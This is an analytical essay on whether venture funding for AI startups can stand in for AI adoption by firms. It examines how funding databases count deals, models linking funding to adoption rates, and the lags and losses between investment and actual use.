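# Whether AI startup funding is a usable proxy for AI adoption in the economy

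## What it means for startup funding to stand in for AI adoption

AI adoption is the use of artificial intelligence by businesses in their ordinary work. Outsiders cannot easily see how far it has gone, so they often look at startup funding, the money that investors put into young AI companies. Funding then serves as a proxy, an easily observed quantity used in place of one that is hard to observe.

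AI's share of startup funding in the United States is currently much larger than the share of firms using AI. Investors put 515.8 billion dollars into US startups in the first nine months of 2026, and 82.7 percent of it went to AI companies, according to the National Venture Capital Association, which compiles the figures with the data firm PitchBook (NVCA, 2026). Over the two weeks to 4 October, 24.6 percent of US firms with employees told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in some part of the business, according to the running table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

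The two figures are compatible because one counts dollars of funding and the other counts firms using AI, and an investor who buys shares in a startup is paying for sales it may make years later. But anyone who uses the funding figure as a guide to adoption is relying on a rule for converting dollars into a number of firms, usually without writing the rule down.

### What the words mean

Venture capital is money that investors put into private, usually young companies in exchange for shares, in the hope of rapid growth. Companies raise it in rounds, each a separate sale of shares. The OECD brief *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* describes the usual order. A seed round pays for a prototype and a first test of the market, a Series A pays for scaling the product and finding customers, and later rounds pay for expansion, new products or infrastructure. Funding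 totals add these rounds together and count every dollar equally, though the rounds differ enormously in size. FileAI of Singapore raised 14 million dollars in its Series A, while Anysphere, the American maker of the code editor Cursor, raised 900 million in its Series C.

An AI startup is a young private company that a database or agency has classified as developing AI or building its product on AI. Each source uses its own criteria. The OECD gets its deal data from Preqin, a British firm that sells data on capital markets, and identifies AI companies using Preqin's industry categories and an automated keyword analysis of what each company does.

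The adoption rate is the share of firms that use AI at all in a given period. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, describes two businesses, one whose workers need AI to make what customers pay for and one that has only automated its customer service. A yes-or-no question counts them the same. Intensity of use is how much AI an adopting firm uses, measured for example by spending per employee or the number of tasks involved, and it can be low where the adoption rate is high. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of the firms were using AI, but the executives' own use averaged an hour and a half a week.

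Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users over time. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper built on Census Bureau data, divides it into three layers: whether a firm uses AI, in which business functions, and for which of its workers' tasks. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of US firms used AI in at least one function. Weighted by employment, which counts large firms more heavily, the figure was 32 percent. Among adopters, 57 percent used AI in three functions or fewer.

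### Why people reach for funding data

There used to be almost no alternative to startup funding as a measure of AI adoption. In *Measuring Firms' Technology Use with Employees' Job Data*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2021) wrote that patents show which firms produce a new technology, but researchers often cannot observe which firms use it, or how intensively. In December 2021 they described AI as a technology without firm-level data, and they used the AI skills listed in 235 million American résumés as a proxy. They were also wary of surveys, because response rates vary and answers depend on how the question is worded.

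The OECD's series on AI startup funding begins in 2012, while the Census Bureau's two-weekly survey has asked about AI only since September 2023, when 3.7 percent of firms reported using it, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The funding figures also arrive quickly. By 9 January 2026 the OECD had a total for all of 2025, covering the same kind of transaction in every country and priced in a single currency. Its database holds nearly 85,000 deals in more than 33,000 AI firms, and no adoption survey comes near that coverage. The latest year is always provisional, though, because Preqin often adds deals late, especially smaller ones.

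The most persuasive argument for the proxy is that investors have money at stake, which is a better reason to use it than convenience. A benchmark score shows only that a model can do a task, whereas a funding round shows that an investor expected customers to pay for having it done, and so also weighed cost, trust and demand. Funding ought therefore to contain information about use that purely technical measures lack, but only if investors are good judges of these things.

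### The proxy in use

The OECD's brief offers venture capital figures as evidence of "where, how and at what rate AI is being developed and used across sectors". The figures are evidence of development, but they give no separate support for the claim about use, because every number in the series records money going into companies that make AI products. The brief does warn that venture capital offers only one vantage point and leaves out what public companies and governments invest internally.

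Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI use funding to help rank countries in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*. They score 36 countries on 42 indicators, which they group into eight "pillars" and describe as proxies for the underlying concepts. Of the ten indicators in the economy pillar, four are sums invested in AI, a fifth is the number of newly funded AI companies, and the other five concern hiring and skills. The team considered including the share of businesses using AI but left it out because the surveys cover too few countries. Yet they present the sub-index built from investment, talent and jobs as capturing how countries lead in "integrating AI into their economies", which is close to a definition of adoption.

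Each indicator runs from 0 for the lowest country to 100 for the highest. In 2023 the United States had the most private AI investment, at $67.22 billion, and China was second with $7.76 billion. China can therefore have scored no more than 12 on that indicator, and the remaining countries scored less. As a result, the indicator barely distinguishes between the 35 countries other than the United States.

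An index that includes startup funding can be presented as a measure of adoption even if its researchers didn't intend that. The Portuguese version of Stanford HAI's press release, *Estados Unidos, China e Reino Unido lideram o ranking mundial*, describes the Global AI Vibrancy Tool's list as a world ranking of "adoção de IA" (AI adoption). WITSA (2026), an international federation of technology industry associations, also makes the formation and funding of AI companies one of the seven pillars of its index, but it uses the safer term "capability" for what the index measures.

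The most carefully argued use of startup funding as a proxy for AI adoption comes from labour economics. Many researchers have estimated AI exposure, the extent to which AI could do an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it for them. In *Follow the money*, Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues (2024) object that such estimates measure technical potential and reveal little about actual adoption, so they look at what investors have backed. They paired almost 1,000 AI startups from the portfolio of Y Combinator, an American accelerator that typically pays 500,000 dollars for 7 percent of a company, with official descriptions of more than 1,000 occupations. For each pair, they had Meta's Llama 3 language model judge whether the startup's product could take over at least one essential task of the job. An occupation's score is the number of startups judged able to do so, rescaled.

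General office clerks ranked highest on the index. Magistrate judges and paediatric surgeons ranked near the bottom, even though conventional measures tend to rate highly skilled work as exposed. This pattern is plausible, and the index probably reflects the lack of interest in selling or buying an automated judge, which the older measures miss. But Fenoaltea and colleagues set out to measure "near-future, actual exposure", and their procedure uses no data on customers. One of the startups behind the clerks' score, Nowadays, makes an AI planner for corporate events, and it adds to the score even if no office uses the product.

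### A rule for turning funding into adoption

Write A for the adoption rate in some place and period, and F for the funding. The simplest rule connecting them is a straight line:

A = a + bF + error

The term a is the adoption that would exist without venture funding, since firms also write their own AI software or buy it from established companies. It could be large. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that AI-related capital spending of every kind in the EU may have reached 294 billion euros in 2023, about 2.4 times worldwide venture investment in AI firms. The term b is how many percentage points of adoption go with each extra billion dollars of funding. The error term covers everything else that affects measured adoption, from a change in the law to a badly worded survey question.

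To use the rule, a researcher estimates a and b from years or countries where both A and F are known, then applies them to a case where only F is known. A positive b means that adoption tends to be higher where funding is higher, which is all that a chart of two rising lines can establish. Applying the estimates to a new case also requires b to have the same value there as in the original cases.

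Suppose, hypothetically, that for several years each 10 billion dollars of funding went with one more percentage point of adoption. Then investors put 100 billion into a few developers of large models, which spend it on data centres. Applying the earlier ratio gives a rise of ten points. If adoption actually rises by two points, b is still positive and both lines still slope upward, but the estimate is five times too large. Such concentration is plausible, since NVCA attributes much of the activity of 2026 to a handful of very large rounds.

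Even without a change of that kind, b is also likely to move, because a share of firms cannot pass 100 percent while funding has no ceiling. The OECD's annual total for AI rose from 8.3 billion dollars in 2012 to 258.7 billion in 2025, a factor of 31, and an adoption rate that starts above a few percent cannot grow by that much. Economists can replace the line with a curve that flattens near the top, but then the curve's slope parameter has to be stable instead.

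The value of b also depends on how adoption and funding are measured. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. Tabarrok notes that the measured rate jumped from about 10 to about 18 percent. A value of b estimated from answers to the old question can't be applied to answers to the new one. It also matters whether F counts dollars or companies. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), private AI investment grew by 127.5 percent in 2025, while the number of newly funded AI companies grew by 71 percent.

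The equation does not require funding to cause adoption. Both might respond to something else, such as better models, and funding would still be a usable proxy as long as better models changed both in the same proportion.

### Five tests

A proxy can be good for one purpose and useless for another, so whether startup funding is a usable proxy for AI adoption depends on what it is used for. People might use it for at least five purposes.

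The most demanding question is about the level of adoption, the percentage of firms that use AI now. Answering it requires reliable values of both a and b, and a choice of which adoption rate to estimate. The Census Bureau estimates that about a quarter of US firms use AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses payment records, reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. A single funding total cannot match both rates. To pass, funding would have to reproduce one specified adoption rate in years not used to estimate the rule.

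Funding can more easily indicate whether adoption is rising or falling. For that, the two only have to be positively related, with an error that is small compared with the change being measured. This is a weak test while both are rising, because almost anything that has grown since 2023 would pass it. Years when funding fell are more informative, such as 2021 to 2023, when the OECD's total for AI declined.

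For funding to show when adoption will turn, the lag between the two has to be steady, and there is some reason to doubt that it is. Seed money arrives before there is a product to adopt, while late-stage money often goes to companies that already have many customers. Adoption could even come before funding, if investors put money in once they see firms buying. Funding would then still describe the past tolerably well, but it would not help with forecasting.

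Funding can be used to rank places and industries by adoption without knowing a or b, as long as a and b do not vary enough between cases to change the order. That condition may fail, because a database files a deal under the startup's country and industry, and its customers may be in others. Between 2012 and 2022, mobility and autonomous vehicles attracted the most AI venture money of any industry, at $147.4 billion. The OECD reads that as a sign that investors believed AI could solve large transport problems. The ranking therefore reflects expectations, and whether it also reflects use has to be checked separately.

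The last aspect of adoption is the kind of use, meaning which tasks and business functions firms give to AI. A total in dollars can't show this, but descriptions of the funded companies give some information about it, and Fenoaltea and colleagues use those descriptions. Funding records could therefore be a good guide to the kind of use and a poor guide to the level of adoption. For example, we can know that many startups are aiming at the work of office clerks without estimating how many offices have bought anything.

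## How venture money could lead to use, and where the link breaks

A startup with nothing to sell yet has no revenue to pay engineers or rent computers, so it needs outside money to build its product. Later rounds pay for the salespeople who take the product to customers. The OECD credits venture capital with having "drastically accelerated AI's diffusion". The economists Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf study financing risk, the danger that a sound startup will find no one to fund its next round. They propose that extremely novel technologies may even need "hot" financial markets to get through their first period of discovery or diffusion.

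The argument against using startup funding as a proxy for AI adoption is that funding leads to use only through several steps, each of which takes time and loses some of the money. Firms can also start using AI without involving a startup.

### One dollar, from the funding round to the office

Funding statistics count venture money when the round closes, but investors may have committed it years earlier. Venture firms raise their money from pension funds, university endowments and similar institutions, which pledge it in advance. Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2021), in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, put the usual time for drawing on those pledges at three to five years. A round that closes in 2026 may therefore contain money that a pension fund promised in 2022.

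The startup then spends the dollar on staff and computing, typically within about two years. Little of it is lost at this step, but it can end up far from where the database recorded it. In 2025, AI firms in IT infrastructure and hosting took 42 percent of AI venture money. The OECD counts model developers such as Anthropic and Mistral in that category, and such companies spend heavily on data centres. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), who trace AI spending through the US national accounts, describe data centres as indispensable for meeting worldwide demand for AI services. A dollar recorded in California can therefore support use in Brazil. Wang and Chen (2026) write in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that the valuations of model developers may rest partly on circular financing. For example, a chip maker might invest in a startup that spends the money on the chip maker's products. The funding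 total rises by the full amount, although the deal works partly as a discount on chips.

Turning the spending into a product takes a few months for an application built on someone else's model and several years for a new kind of chip. Many startups never finish a product or find no market for it. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 US startups that received their first early-stage money between 1985 and 2004. By the end of 2010, 27 percent had gone bankrupt, or 55 percent when counting those still private more than five years after their last round. The share of dollars lost is probably smaller than these shares of companies, because investors pay in stages and stop when early results are poor.

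Winning customers takes further months or years, and a funded startup can make sales without raising the adoption rate. The rate covers only firms, so sales to consumers don't count. A sale to a firm that already uses AI increases how much that firm uses it, but the survey had already counted the firm as an adopter.

Regular use can take longest of all, because the customer may have to reorganise its work first. Wang and Chen cite Paul David's 1990 comparison of the electric dynamo and the computer, in which the need to reorganise delayed productivity gains. Some customers give up before reaching regular use. A yes-or-no survey may count a firm as an adopter from its first trial, so this last delay matters less for the adoption rate than for the intensity of use.

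An example with invented numbers shows how the losses combine. Investors put 100 million dollars into ten startups that sell AI software to businesses, 10 million each. Five use up their 50 million and fail before they have anything to sell. The other five launch after eighteen months and spend 20 million of their 50 million on sales. At 10,000 dollars per customer, this wins them 2,000 business customers by the end of year three. Of these, 1,400 were already using some AI tool, so 600 are new adopters. By the end of year four, 200 of the 600 have cancelled and gone back to working without AI.

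The 100 million dollars has added 400 adopting firms, or one for every 250,000 dollars of funding. In an economy of five million firms, that raises the adoption rate by 0.008 percentage points, so b in the straight-line rule A = a + bF would be 0.08 points per billion dollars.

Now suppose that AI has spread, so that 85 percent of the customers already used it instead of 70 percent. That leaves 300 new adopters, and if a third of them cancel as before, 200 remain. This halves b, even though the startups are as good at building and selling as they were.

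The example understates the effect of venture capital because it stops at year four. A surviving company that covers its costs keeps winning customers in later years without further funding. The full effect of the 100 million could be several times larger, and much of it would come long after the year in which the database recorded the money.

### A yearly flow against a share of firms

Even if no money were lost between investment and use, one year's funding would not by itself show that year's adoption rate. Funding is a flow, measured in dollars per year, while the adoption rate is a stock, because it includes every firm that adopted in earlier years and has not stopped.

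The trouble gets worse because adoption rarely rises in a straight line. Economists often describe diffusion with an S-shaped curve, the logistic:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here K is the ceiling that adoption approaches, r sets the speed, and m is the year in which adoption reaches half of K. Adoption, A, rises at the rate rA(1 − A/K). The rise is slow at first, when there are few users for other firms to learn from, and slow again near the end, when few firms are left to adopt.

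The table below uses invented values, with a ceiling of 80 percent, a speed of 0.8 and a midpoint in year 5. It also assumes that investors provide exactly 10 billion dollars for every percentage point that adoption rises in the same year.

| Year | Adoption rate | Rise during the year | Funding that year | Funding since year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.7 points | $17 billion | $17 billion |
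| 3 | 13% | 6.8 points | $68 billion | $120 billion |
| 5 | 40% | 15.2 points | $152 billion | $386 billion |
| 6 | 55% | 15.2 points | $152 billion | $538 billion |
| 8 | 73% | 6.8 points | $68 billion | $719 billion |
| 10 | 79% | 1.7 points | $17 billion | $771 billion |

This example assumes that annual funding tracks new adoption exactly. Yet funding is 68 billion dollars both in year 3, when the adoption rate is 13 percent, and in year 8, when it is 73 percent. After year 6, funding falls every year while the adoption rate keeps rising, so charting the two together would make the proxy look broken. Annual funding still tracks the yearly rise in adoption exactly, and accumulated funding tracks the adoption rate exactly.

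The OECD's figure for AI venture investment fell from 257.3 billion dollars in 2021 to 123.6 billion in 2023. Investors were still adding to the money AI companies had already received, so the fall is a reason to expect slower growth in adoption, not a decline.

Accumulating funding brings a difficulty of its own, because old money loses its effect as companies fail and products go out of date. A researcher can allow for this by letting past funding fade:

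S(t) = (1 − d) × S(t − 1) + F(t)

S is the accumulated stock of funding, F is the year's funding, and d is the share of the old stock that stops mattering each year. Researchers can't observe d directly, so they have to choose a value for it, as well as a lag between funding and use. With only a few years of adoption data, many combinations of d and the lag will fit about equally well. Accumulated funding also rises almost every year, so it will correlate with anything else that rises. Comparing changes in accumulated funding with changes in adoption is a better test, because they are much less likely to match by chance.

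### Why investors provide the money

What funding can reveal about adoption also depends on why funding rises and falls. If investors are mostly forecasting how much customers will use and pay for AI, funding should rise some years before adoption does and fall once investors expect rapid growth to end soon. There is some evidence that experienced investors forecast sensibly. Janeway and colleagues describe a study by Gompers and others covering 1975 to 1998. It found that the venture firms with the most experience in an industry invested more when the stock market signalled opportunities there, and their results did not suffer.

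Venture funding could be a misleading proxy for adoption even if investors forecast well. In a 2009 model by Pástor and Veronesi, which Janeway and colleagues also review, people first try a new technology on a small scale and adopt it widely only if it proves productive. Share prices rise on the good news about future profits. As adoption becomes widespread, the technology's risks become risks to the whole economy, which investors cannot avoid by diversifying, and prices fall even though nobody in the model has made a mistake. If venture funding follows share prices, as it often does, it could drop just as adoption takes off.

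Funding may also change because the supply of venture money changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Pension funds tend to put more into venture capital after high returns, although those returns come from investments made seven to ten years earlier. Low interest rates may also push institutions towards riskier assets. Janeway and colleagues report an estimate by Gompers and Lerner that doubling the money committed to venture funds raised startup valuations by 7 to 20 percent. Part of the extra money therefore paid for the same companies at higher prices.

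Abundant money also changes which companies get funded. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's sample, a startup first funded in a quarter at the 75th percentile for the number of startups funded had a 35 percent chance of going bankrupt, compared with 20 percent at the 25th percentile. But the startups from busier quarters that reached the stock market were worth about 54 million dollars more on their first day, and they had more patents. Investors seem to have backed riskier companies in hot markets, rather than worse ones. The pattern held when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared each venture firm's investments with its own at other times, so inexperienced investors rushing in don't fully explain it.

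New technology could have caused both the boom and the risk. To separate the effect of funding from that of technology, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the money that leveraged buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds buy established, profitable companies, but they raise money from the same institutions as venture funds, so when buyouts do well, venture investors tend to have more money too, whatever startups are doing. The estimated effect on risk was larger when they used only the changes in venture funding that buyout fundraising predicted. The method assumes that buyout fundraising is not otherwise connected to how risky inventions are two years later, which is plausible but hard to prove. The sample also ends well before the current AI boom.

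If this account is right, funding can rise even when no one expects more use of AI. b would also differ between hot and cold markets, though it's unclear in which direction, because in hot markets more companies fail but the successes are bigger. The error should certainly be larger in a boom, when a given billion dollars could lead to almost no adoption or to a product that half the economy uses.

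Carlota Perez, a scholar of technological revolutions, describes the early decades of each revolution as experimental and led by finance, and the later decades as centred on production, with the state giving direction (Lebdioui 2025, *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*). The wider benefits to society come in the later period. Wang and Chen call the two phases installation and deployment. On this account, a funding boom is a sign that wide use is still to come, perhaps decades away, so funding would be high when adoption is low. Funding would therefore be a poor guide to the level of adoption and no guide to when it will rise.

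However, it is doubtful that the sequence applies to AI on its own. Perez (2024) argues in *What Is AI's Place in History?* that AI is a key development within the information and communications revolution that began with the microprocessor in the 1970s, not a new revolution. If so, firms already have most of the computers, networks and online software that AI needs, and adoption could follow funding quickly. Citing Perez to show that today's AI funding must precede a long wait, or a golden age, applies the sequence to something she doesn't consider a separate revolution.

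All these explanations fit the joint rise of funding and adoption since 2023. They differ on what follows a fall in funding, so telling them apart requires data from completed booms and busts. If funding fell because investors correctly forecast slower adoption, adoption growth should slow within a few years. If it fell only because institutions had less money to invest, adoption need not slow much. If Perez's sequence holds, the broadest adoption should come after the fall.

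### Adoption that needs no startup

A firm can begin using AI without buying anything from a startup. The supplier of its email or accounting software may add AI features to a product the firm already pays for, and one such update can turn thousands of firms into users within weeks. Larger firms may have their own engineers build a system. Others use free chatbots or open models, which anyone can download and run. EPRS (2024), the European Parliament's research service, lists ten examples of large language models, and four of them come from established technology companies: Alibaba, Google, Meta and Tencent. It marks Alibaba's and Meta's models as open source. A firm that runs one of those adds to adoption but not to venture funding.

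Venture money can also fund use directly, without a paying customer, as when investors cover the cost of a startup's free chatbot.

These routes belong in a, the adoption that would exist without venture funding. This baseline probably did not stay constant, because large vendors were adding AI to their software in the same years that funding surged. A researcher who treats a as fixed will attribute the vendors' effect to funding and overestimate b.

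Venture capital also suits only some kinds of innovation. Janeway and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 0.5 percent of the firms founded in the US each year receive venture capital. Lerner and Nanda (2020) argue in a review that only a narrow range of technologies meets the needs of institutional venture investors. Over the past forty years, most of the money has gone to information technology and biotechnology. The 50 largest venture firms raised more than half of all venture capital raised between 2014 and 2018.

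A venture fund usually lasts ten years and earns most of its return from a handful of investments, so it looks for companies that can test an idea cheaply and then grow very fast. A consultancy that installs AI systems in local factories may do a great deal for adoption, but few venture funds would invest in it because it can grow only as fast as it can hire.

The OECD's 2023 figure for the EU, 294 billion euros of capital formation, is 2.4 times worldwide AI venture investment, which gives some idea of how much funding totals leave out. Capital formation is the national accounts term for spending on assets that firms use repeatedly in production, such as machines and software.

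The two figures are not strictly comparable. The 294 billion is the top of a range that starts at 220 billion, and the baseline in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) is 257 billion. The ratio also appears to divide euros by dollars, since 294 divided by the OECD's venture total of 123.6 billion dollars is 2.4 without any conversion. At 2023's average rate of about 1.08 dollars to the euro, the ratio would be 2.6.

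A larger problem is that the comparison is between the EU and the whole world. TelecomTalk's *European Union Says Its AI Investment Is Only 4 Percent* puts Europe's AI venture capital in 2023 at 8 billion dollars. The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* reports a similar amount, with Europe putting 18 percent of 252 billion euros of venture capital into AI between 2020 and 2025, or roughly 8 billion euros a year. The baseline estimate is about 35 times the 8 billion dollar figure.

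But the ratio of 35 is too high for a comparison with capital formation, because Fonteneau and colleagues define investment more broadly than national accountants do. About 41 percent of their total is spending on skills, such as the pay of AI specialists and university teachers, and another 9 percent goes to items such as branding and the organisation of firms. The remaining half, about 129 billion euros, goes to research, data and equipment, which come closest to capital formation. That half is still about 17 times Europe's venture total.

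Some money is also counted twice. Venture capital is a source of finance and the European estimate measures spending, so when a French startup hires engineers with its investors' money, the same euros appear in both figures.

The estimate does not measure use either. Fonteneau and colleagues start from national totals, such as all spending on computer hardware, and multiply them by an assumed AI share. For hardware, they use AI's share of the country's information technology patents. Patents reflect invention, so the estimate will be too low for a country whose firms buy a lot of AI but invent little of it.

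Even errors of this size would not change the conclusion that venture investors supply only a small part of the money Europe spends on AI. Startups may still play a larger part in adoption than that share suggests, because a bank that pays to train its staff in AI may be training them to use a startup's product.

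## What AI funding totals count

The rule A = a + bF treats F, the year's AI funding, as a known number, but published values differ by tens of billions of dollars. Most figures that newspapers and policy reports quote come from four commercial databases: Preqin (which supplies the OECD), PitchBook, Crunchbase and CB Insights. Each compiles its own list of funding rounds and uses its own definition of an AI company.

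For 2025, the OECD reports 258.7 billion dollars of venture investment in AI firms, out of 427.1 billion for all firms. PitchBook reports 512 billion dollars of venture investment worldwide, 52.7 percent of it in AI (GamesBeat, *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments*). Crunchbase's AI total is 211 billion dollars, half of all venture capital (Çelebi, 2026, *Global AI funding hits $211 billion in 2025*). The quarterly AI figures for 2025 in CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) add up to 217.4 billion dollars.

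| Database | AI funding, 2025 | All venture funding, 2025 | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preqin, as the OECD processes it | $258.7 billion | $427.1 billion | 61% |
| PitchBook | about $270 billion | $512 billion | 52.7% |
| Crunchbase | $211 billion | about $420 billion | about 50% |
| CB Insights | $217.4 billion | $470.2 billion | 46% |

PitchBook reports the largest AI total, but the OECD reports the highest AI share of venture funding. The OECD's share is higher because it counts only 168 billion dollars of funding outside AI, compared with 242 billion at PitchBook and 253 billion at CB Insights. Dividing the OECD's AI total by PitchBook's world total would give a share of about 51 percent. The OECD's often-quoted 61 percent therefore partly reflects how little non-AI venture funding its data source, Preqin, records, or how narrowly Preqin defines venture capital.

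### How a database builds its total

Private companies can often sell shares without telling the public, so a database has to find the funding rounds. CB Insights accepts a round if a regulatory filing, the company, an investor, a press release or a credible news report confirms it. Crunchbase began as a directory that anyone could edit, and companies and investors still submit data to it. These methods work well for large rounds, which companies like to announce, and less well for small ones. Hathaway (2019) points out in *Hidden First Rounds* that many Silicon Valley startups raise their first money through unpriced contracts, which turn into shares later. The investor doesn't appear among the shareholders until the startup sells shares at a set price. A startup that fails before then may never enter the database.

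In 2002, Steven Kaplan, Berk Sensoy and Per Strömberg checked two databases against the signed contracts for 143 financing rounds and found that each lacked roughly 15 percent of the rounds. *Venture Capital Data* (Kaplan and Lerner, 2016) surveys the available sources and their weaknesses. *Benchmarking Venture Capital Databases* (Retterath and Braun, 2020) compared eight databases, including all four in the table, with the records of 108 mostly European companies. VentureSource, PitchBook and Crunchbase had the best coverage and accuracy, but CB Insights has since bought VentureSource's data, so the ranking may be out of date. Missing rounds probably affect deal counts more than dollar totals, because databases are unlikely to miss a billion-dollar round.

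Some announcements leave out the amount, and the OECD fills some of these gaps with a median. If 1,000 AI deals in a year had no published amount, they would add 5 billion dollars to the total at the 2025 median of 5 million, or almost 36 billion at the mean of 35.8 million. The median is more sensible because companies that raise very large sums usually disclose them.

The databases also differ on which money they count. In January 2026 Elon Musk's xAI raised 20 billion dollars, of which 7.5 billion was equity, according to CB Insights' *AI of the tiger* (2026). CB Insights counts only the 7.5 billion, because it leaves out all debt except convertible notes. PitchBook and NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) includes rounds that mix debt with equity. It puts the quarter's five largest US rounds, those of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Waymo and Databricks, at a total of 195.6 billion dollars. Subtracting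 122 billion for OpenAI, 30 billion for Anthropic and 16 billion for Waymo leaves 27.6 billion for xAI and Databricks. PitchBook and NVCA also count four rounds above 15 billion, whereas CB Insights lists three. PitchBook therefore almost certainly counted xAI's 12.5 billion dollars of debt, which is more than the 10.5 billion that all the AI startups in Europe raised that quarter by CB Insights' count.

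All of these totals include money from investors other than venture funds. The venture total counts the full 122 billion dollars that OpenAI raised, although CB Insights classifies the deal as the sale of a minority stake to corporations, and the investors included Amazon and Nvidia.

Quarterly funding totals depend on how a database dates money paid in instalments. CB Insights counts each instalment in the quarter it arrives. If investors promise 20 million dollars but release only 8 million until the startup reaches its targets, CB Insights counts 8 million. A database that counts the full sum when the deal is announced will show a higher total for that quarter and a lower total for any later quarter in which the rest is paid.

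### The AI label

The OECD's methodological note, *Preqin data*, counts a company that doesn't develop AI systems as an AI startup only if its products "rely significantly" on them. In practice, the OECD depends partly on a keyword search, with general terms such as "machine learning", techniques such as "neural network", and applications such as "predictive analytics" and "autonomous vehicles". The search checks how somebody described the company and doesn't measure how much its products rely on AI.

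An AI funding total can depend more on how broadly a database defines AI than on how well it finds rounds. PitchBook's *Q3 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* covers 215 deals in 27 fields of technology. PitchBook put 52 of them, about a quarter, in the AI field itself. Including companies that apply AI in other fields raised the share to 58 percent.

CB Insights' list of the largest AI rounds in early 2026 includes Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Saronic, which builds uncrewed ships. Both depend on AI, but Waymo will also have to spend some of its $16 billion on cars. The list also includes Nscale, a British data-centre company, but not DayOne, a data-centre company in Singapore that raised more in the same quarter.

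The most misleading label in the OECD's series is generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The OECD puts funding for it at 35.3 billion dollars in 2025, while S&P Global reports 73.6 billion for three quarters. TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with 163 billion in 2025* (2026) gives a Crunchbase figure of 87 billion for companies that build large general-purpose models. CB Insights reports that OpenAI alone raised 41 billion, more than the OECD's figure for the whole category.

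The OECD's generative AI total must leave out at least one of its five largest AI deals of 2025, because those deals add up to nearly 63 billion dollars, which is more than the total. The likely cause is the search terms listed in the OECD's note, which include "chat gpt", "image generation" and "coding assistant" but not "large language model" or "foundation model". A developer whose description mentions only AI research and safety would count as an AI firm but not as a generative one.

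At the other extreme, Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts AI at "more than a quarter" of world venture funding in 2025. Bain's total for the fourth quarter, about 141 billion dollars, is almost the same as CB Insights' 142.3 billion, so the difference in AI's share must come mainly from which companies each firm labels as AI. By CB Insights' count, developers of large language models took 41 percent of AI funding, or about a fifth of all venture funding. Counting only those developers and the companies that supply their computing could produce a share like Bain's.

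### Why Crunchbase and CB Insights differ

*State of AI*, CB Insights' annual review published in January 2026, put AI funding for 2025 at 225.8 billion dollars, 14.8 billion more than Crunchbase's total. The gap is almost the same for OpenAI and Anthropic alone, which together raised 73.5 billion dollars according to CB Insights and 58.5 billion according to Crunchbase. One possible explanation is that Microsoft and Nvidia said in November 2025 that they would invest up to 15 billion in Anthropic, which one database could count when it was announced and the other only when it was paid. The databases may also differ on other companies in ways that happen to cancel out. Still, how a database treats one or two announcements can change the world total by 7 percent.

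The databases also show different growth rates. Between 2023 and 2025, the OECD's AI total roughly doubled from 123.6 billion dollars, while Crunchbase's more than tripled from 65 billion and CB Insights' more than tripled from 67.3 billion. The dollar increases were fairly close, at 135 billion for the OECD, 146 billion for Crunchbase and 150 billion for CB Insights. The OECD's total is about 40 to 60 billion higher than the other two in both years, perhaps because its broader label adds a similar amount of funding each year.

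Estimates of b, the link between funding and adoption, would vary by only about a tenth between databases if they were based on the change from 2023 to 2025. But comparing percentage growth in funding with growth in adoption would give very different results with OECD and Crunchbase data.

### Later revisions

Databases keep adding and relabelling funding rounds for years. In October 2025, Reuters reported Crunchbase's first count for the third quarter, in which AI took 46 percent of 97 billion dollars in venture funding. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reported that AI's share in Crunchbase's data was 64 percent in the third quarter of 2026, 14 points higher than a year before. That implies 50 percent for the third quarter of 2025, four points above the first count.

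Late reports of small rounds can hardly explain the whole change. If Crunchbase had only added AI rounds, it would have needed nearly $8 billion of them to reach 50 percent. At $5 million each, that would be about 1,600 rounds, nearly as many AI deals as CB Insights now counts for the whole quarter. Crunchbase more likely relabelled some companies as AI or changed the date or size of a few large rounds.

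Late reports have a much larger effect on deal counts. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz compared Crunchbase's data from April 2020 with its data from October that year, and the number of seed rounds had risen from 427 to 719. Hathaway's *Lagged Deals and the Dynamic Nature of Venture Capital Databases* found that revisions are largest for the earliest stages and shrink sharply after the first year.

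CB Insights revised its count of AI deals for the second quarter of 2025 far more than its dollar total. Free Writings' *AI investment reaches all time highs* (2025) gives the early figures as 1,403 deals and 47.3 billion dollars. CB Insights had raised the count to 1,937 by January 2026 and to 2,080 by spring, 48 percent above the original. The dollar total rose only 8 percent, to 51.1 billion.

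Dollar totals that include large rounds can also change a lot after publication. Free Writings reported that AI companies had raised more in the first half of 2025, 116.1 billion dollars, than in all of 2024, 104.7 billion. By spring 2026, CB Insights put the half-year at 92.5 billion and 2024 at 124.3 billion, which made 2024 the larger total. The first quarter of 2025 accounts for the whole decrease in the half-year figure. OpenAI announced a round of up to 40 billion dollars at the end of that quarter and received the money in stages, so later redating may explain much of the decrease. CB Insights may also have labelled AI companies differently in the two sets of reports.

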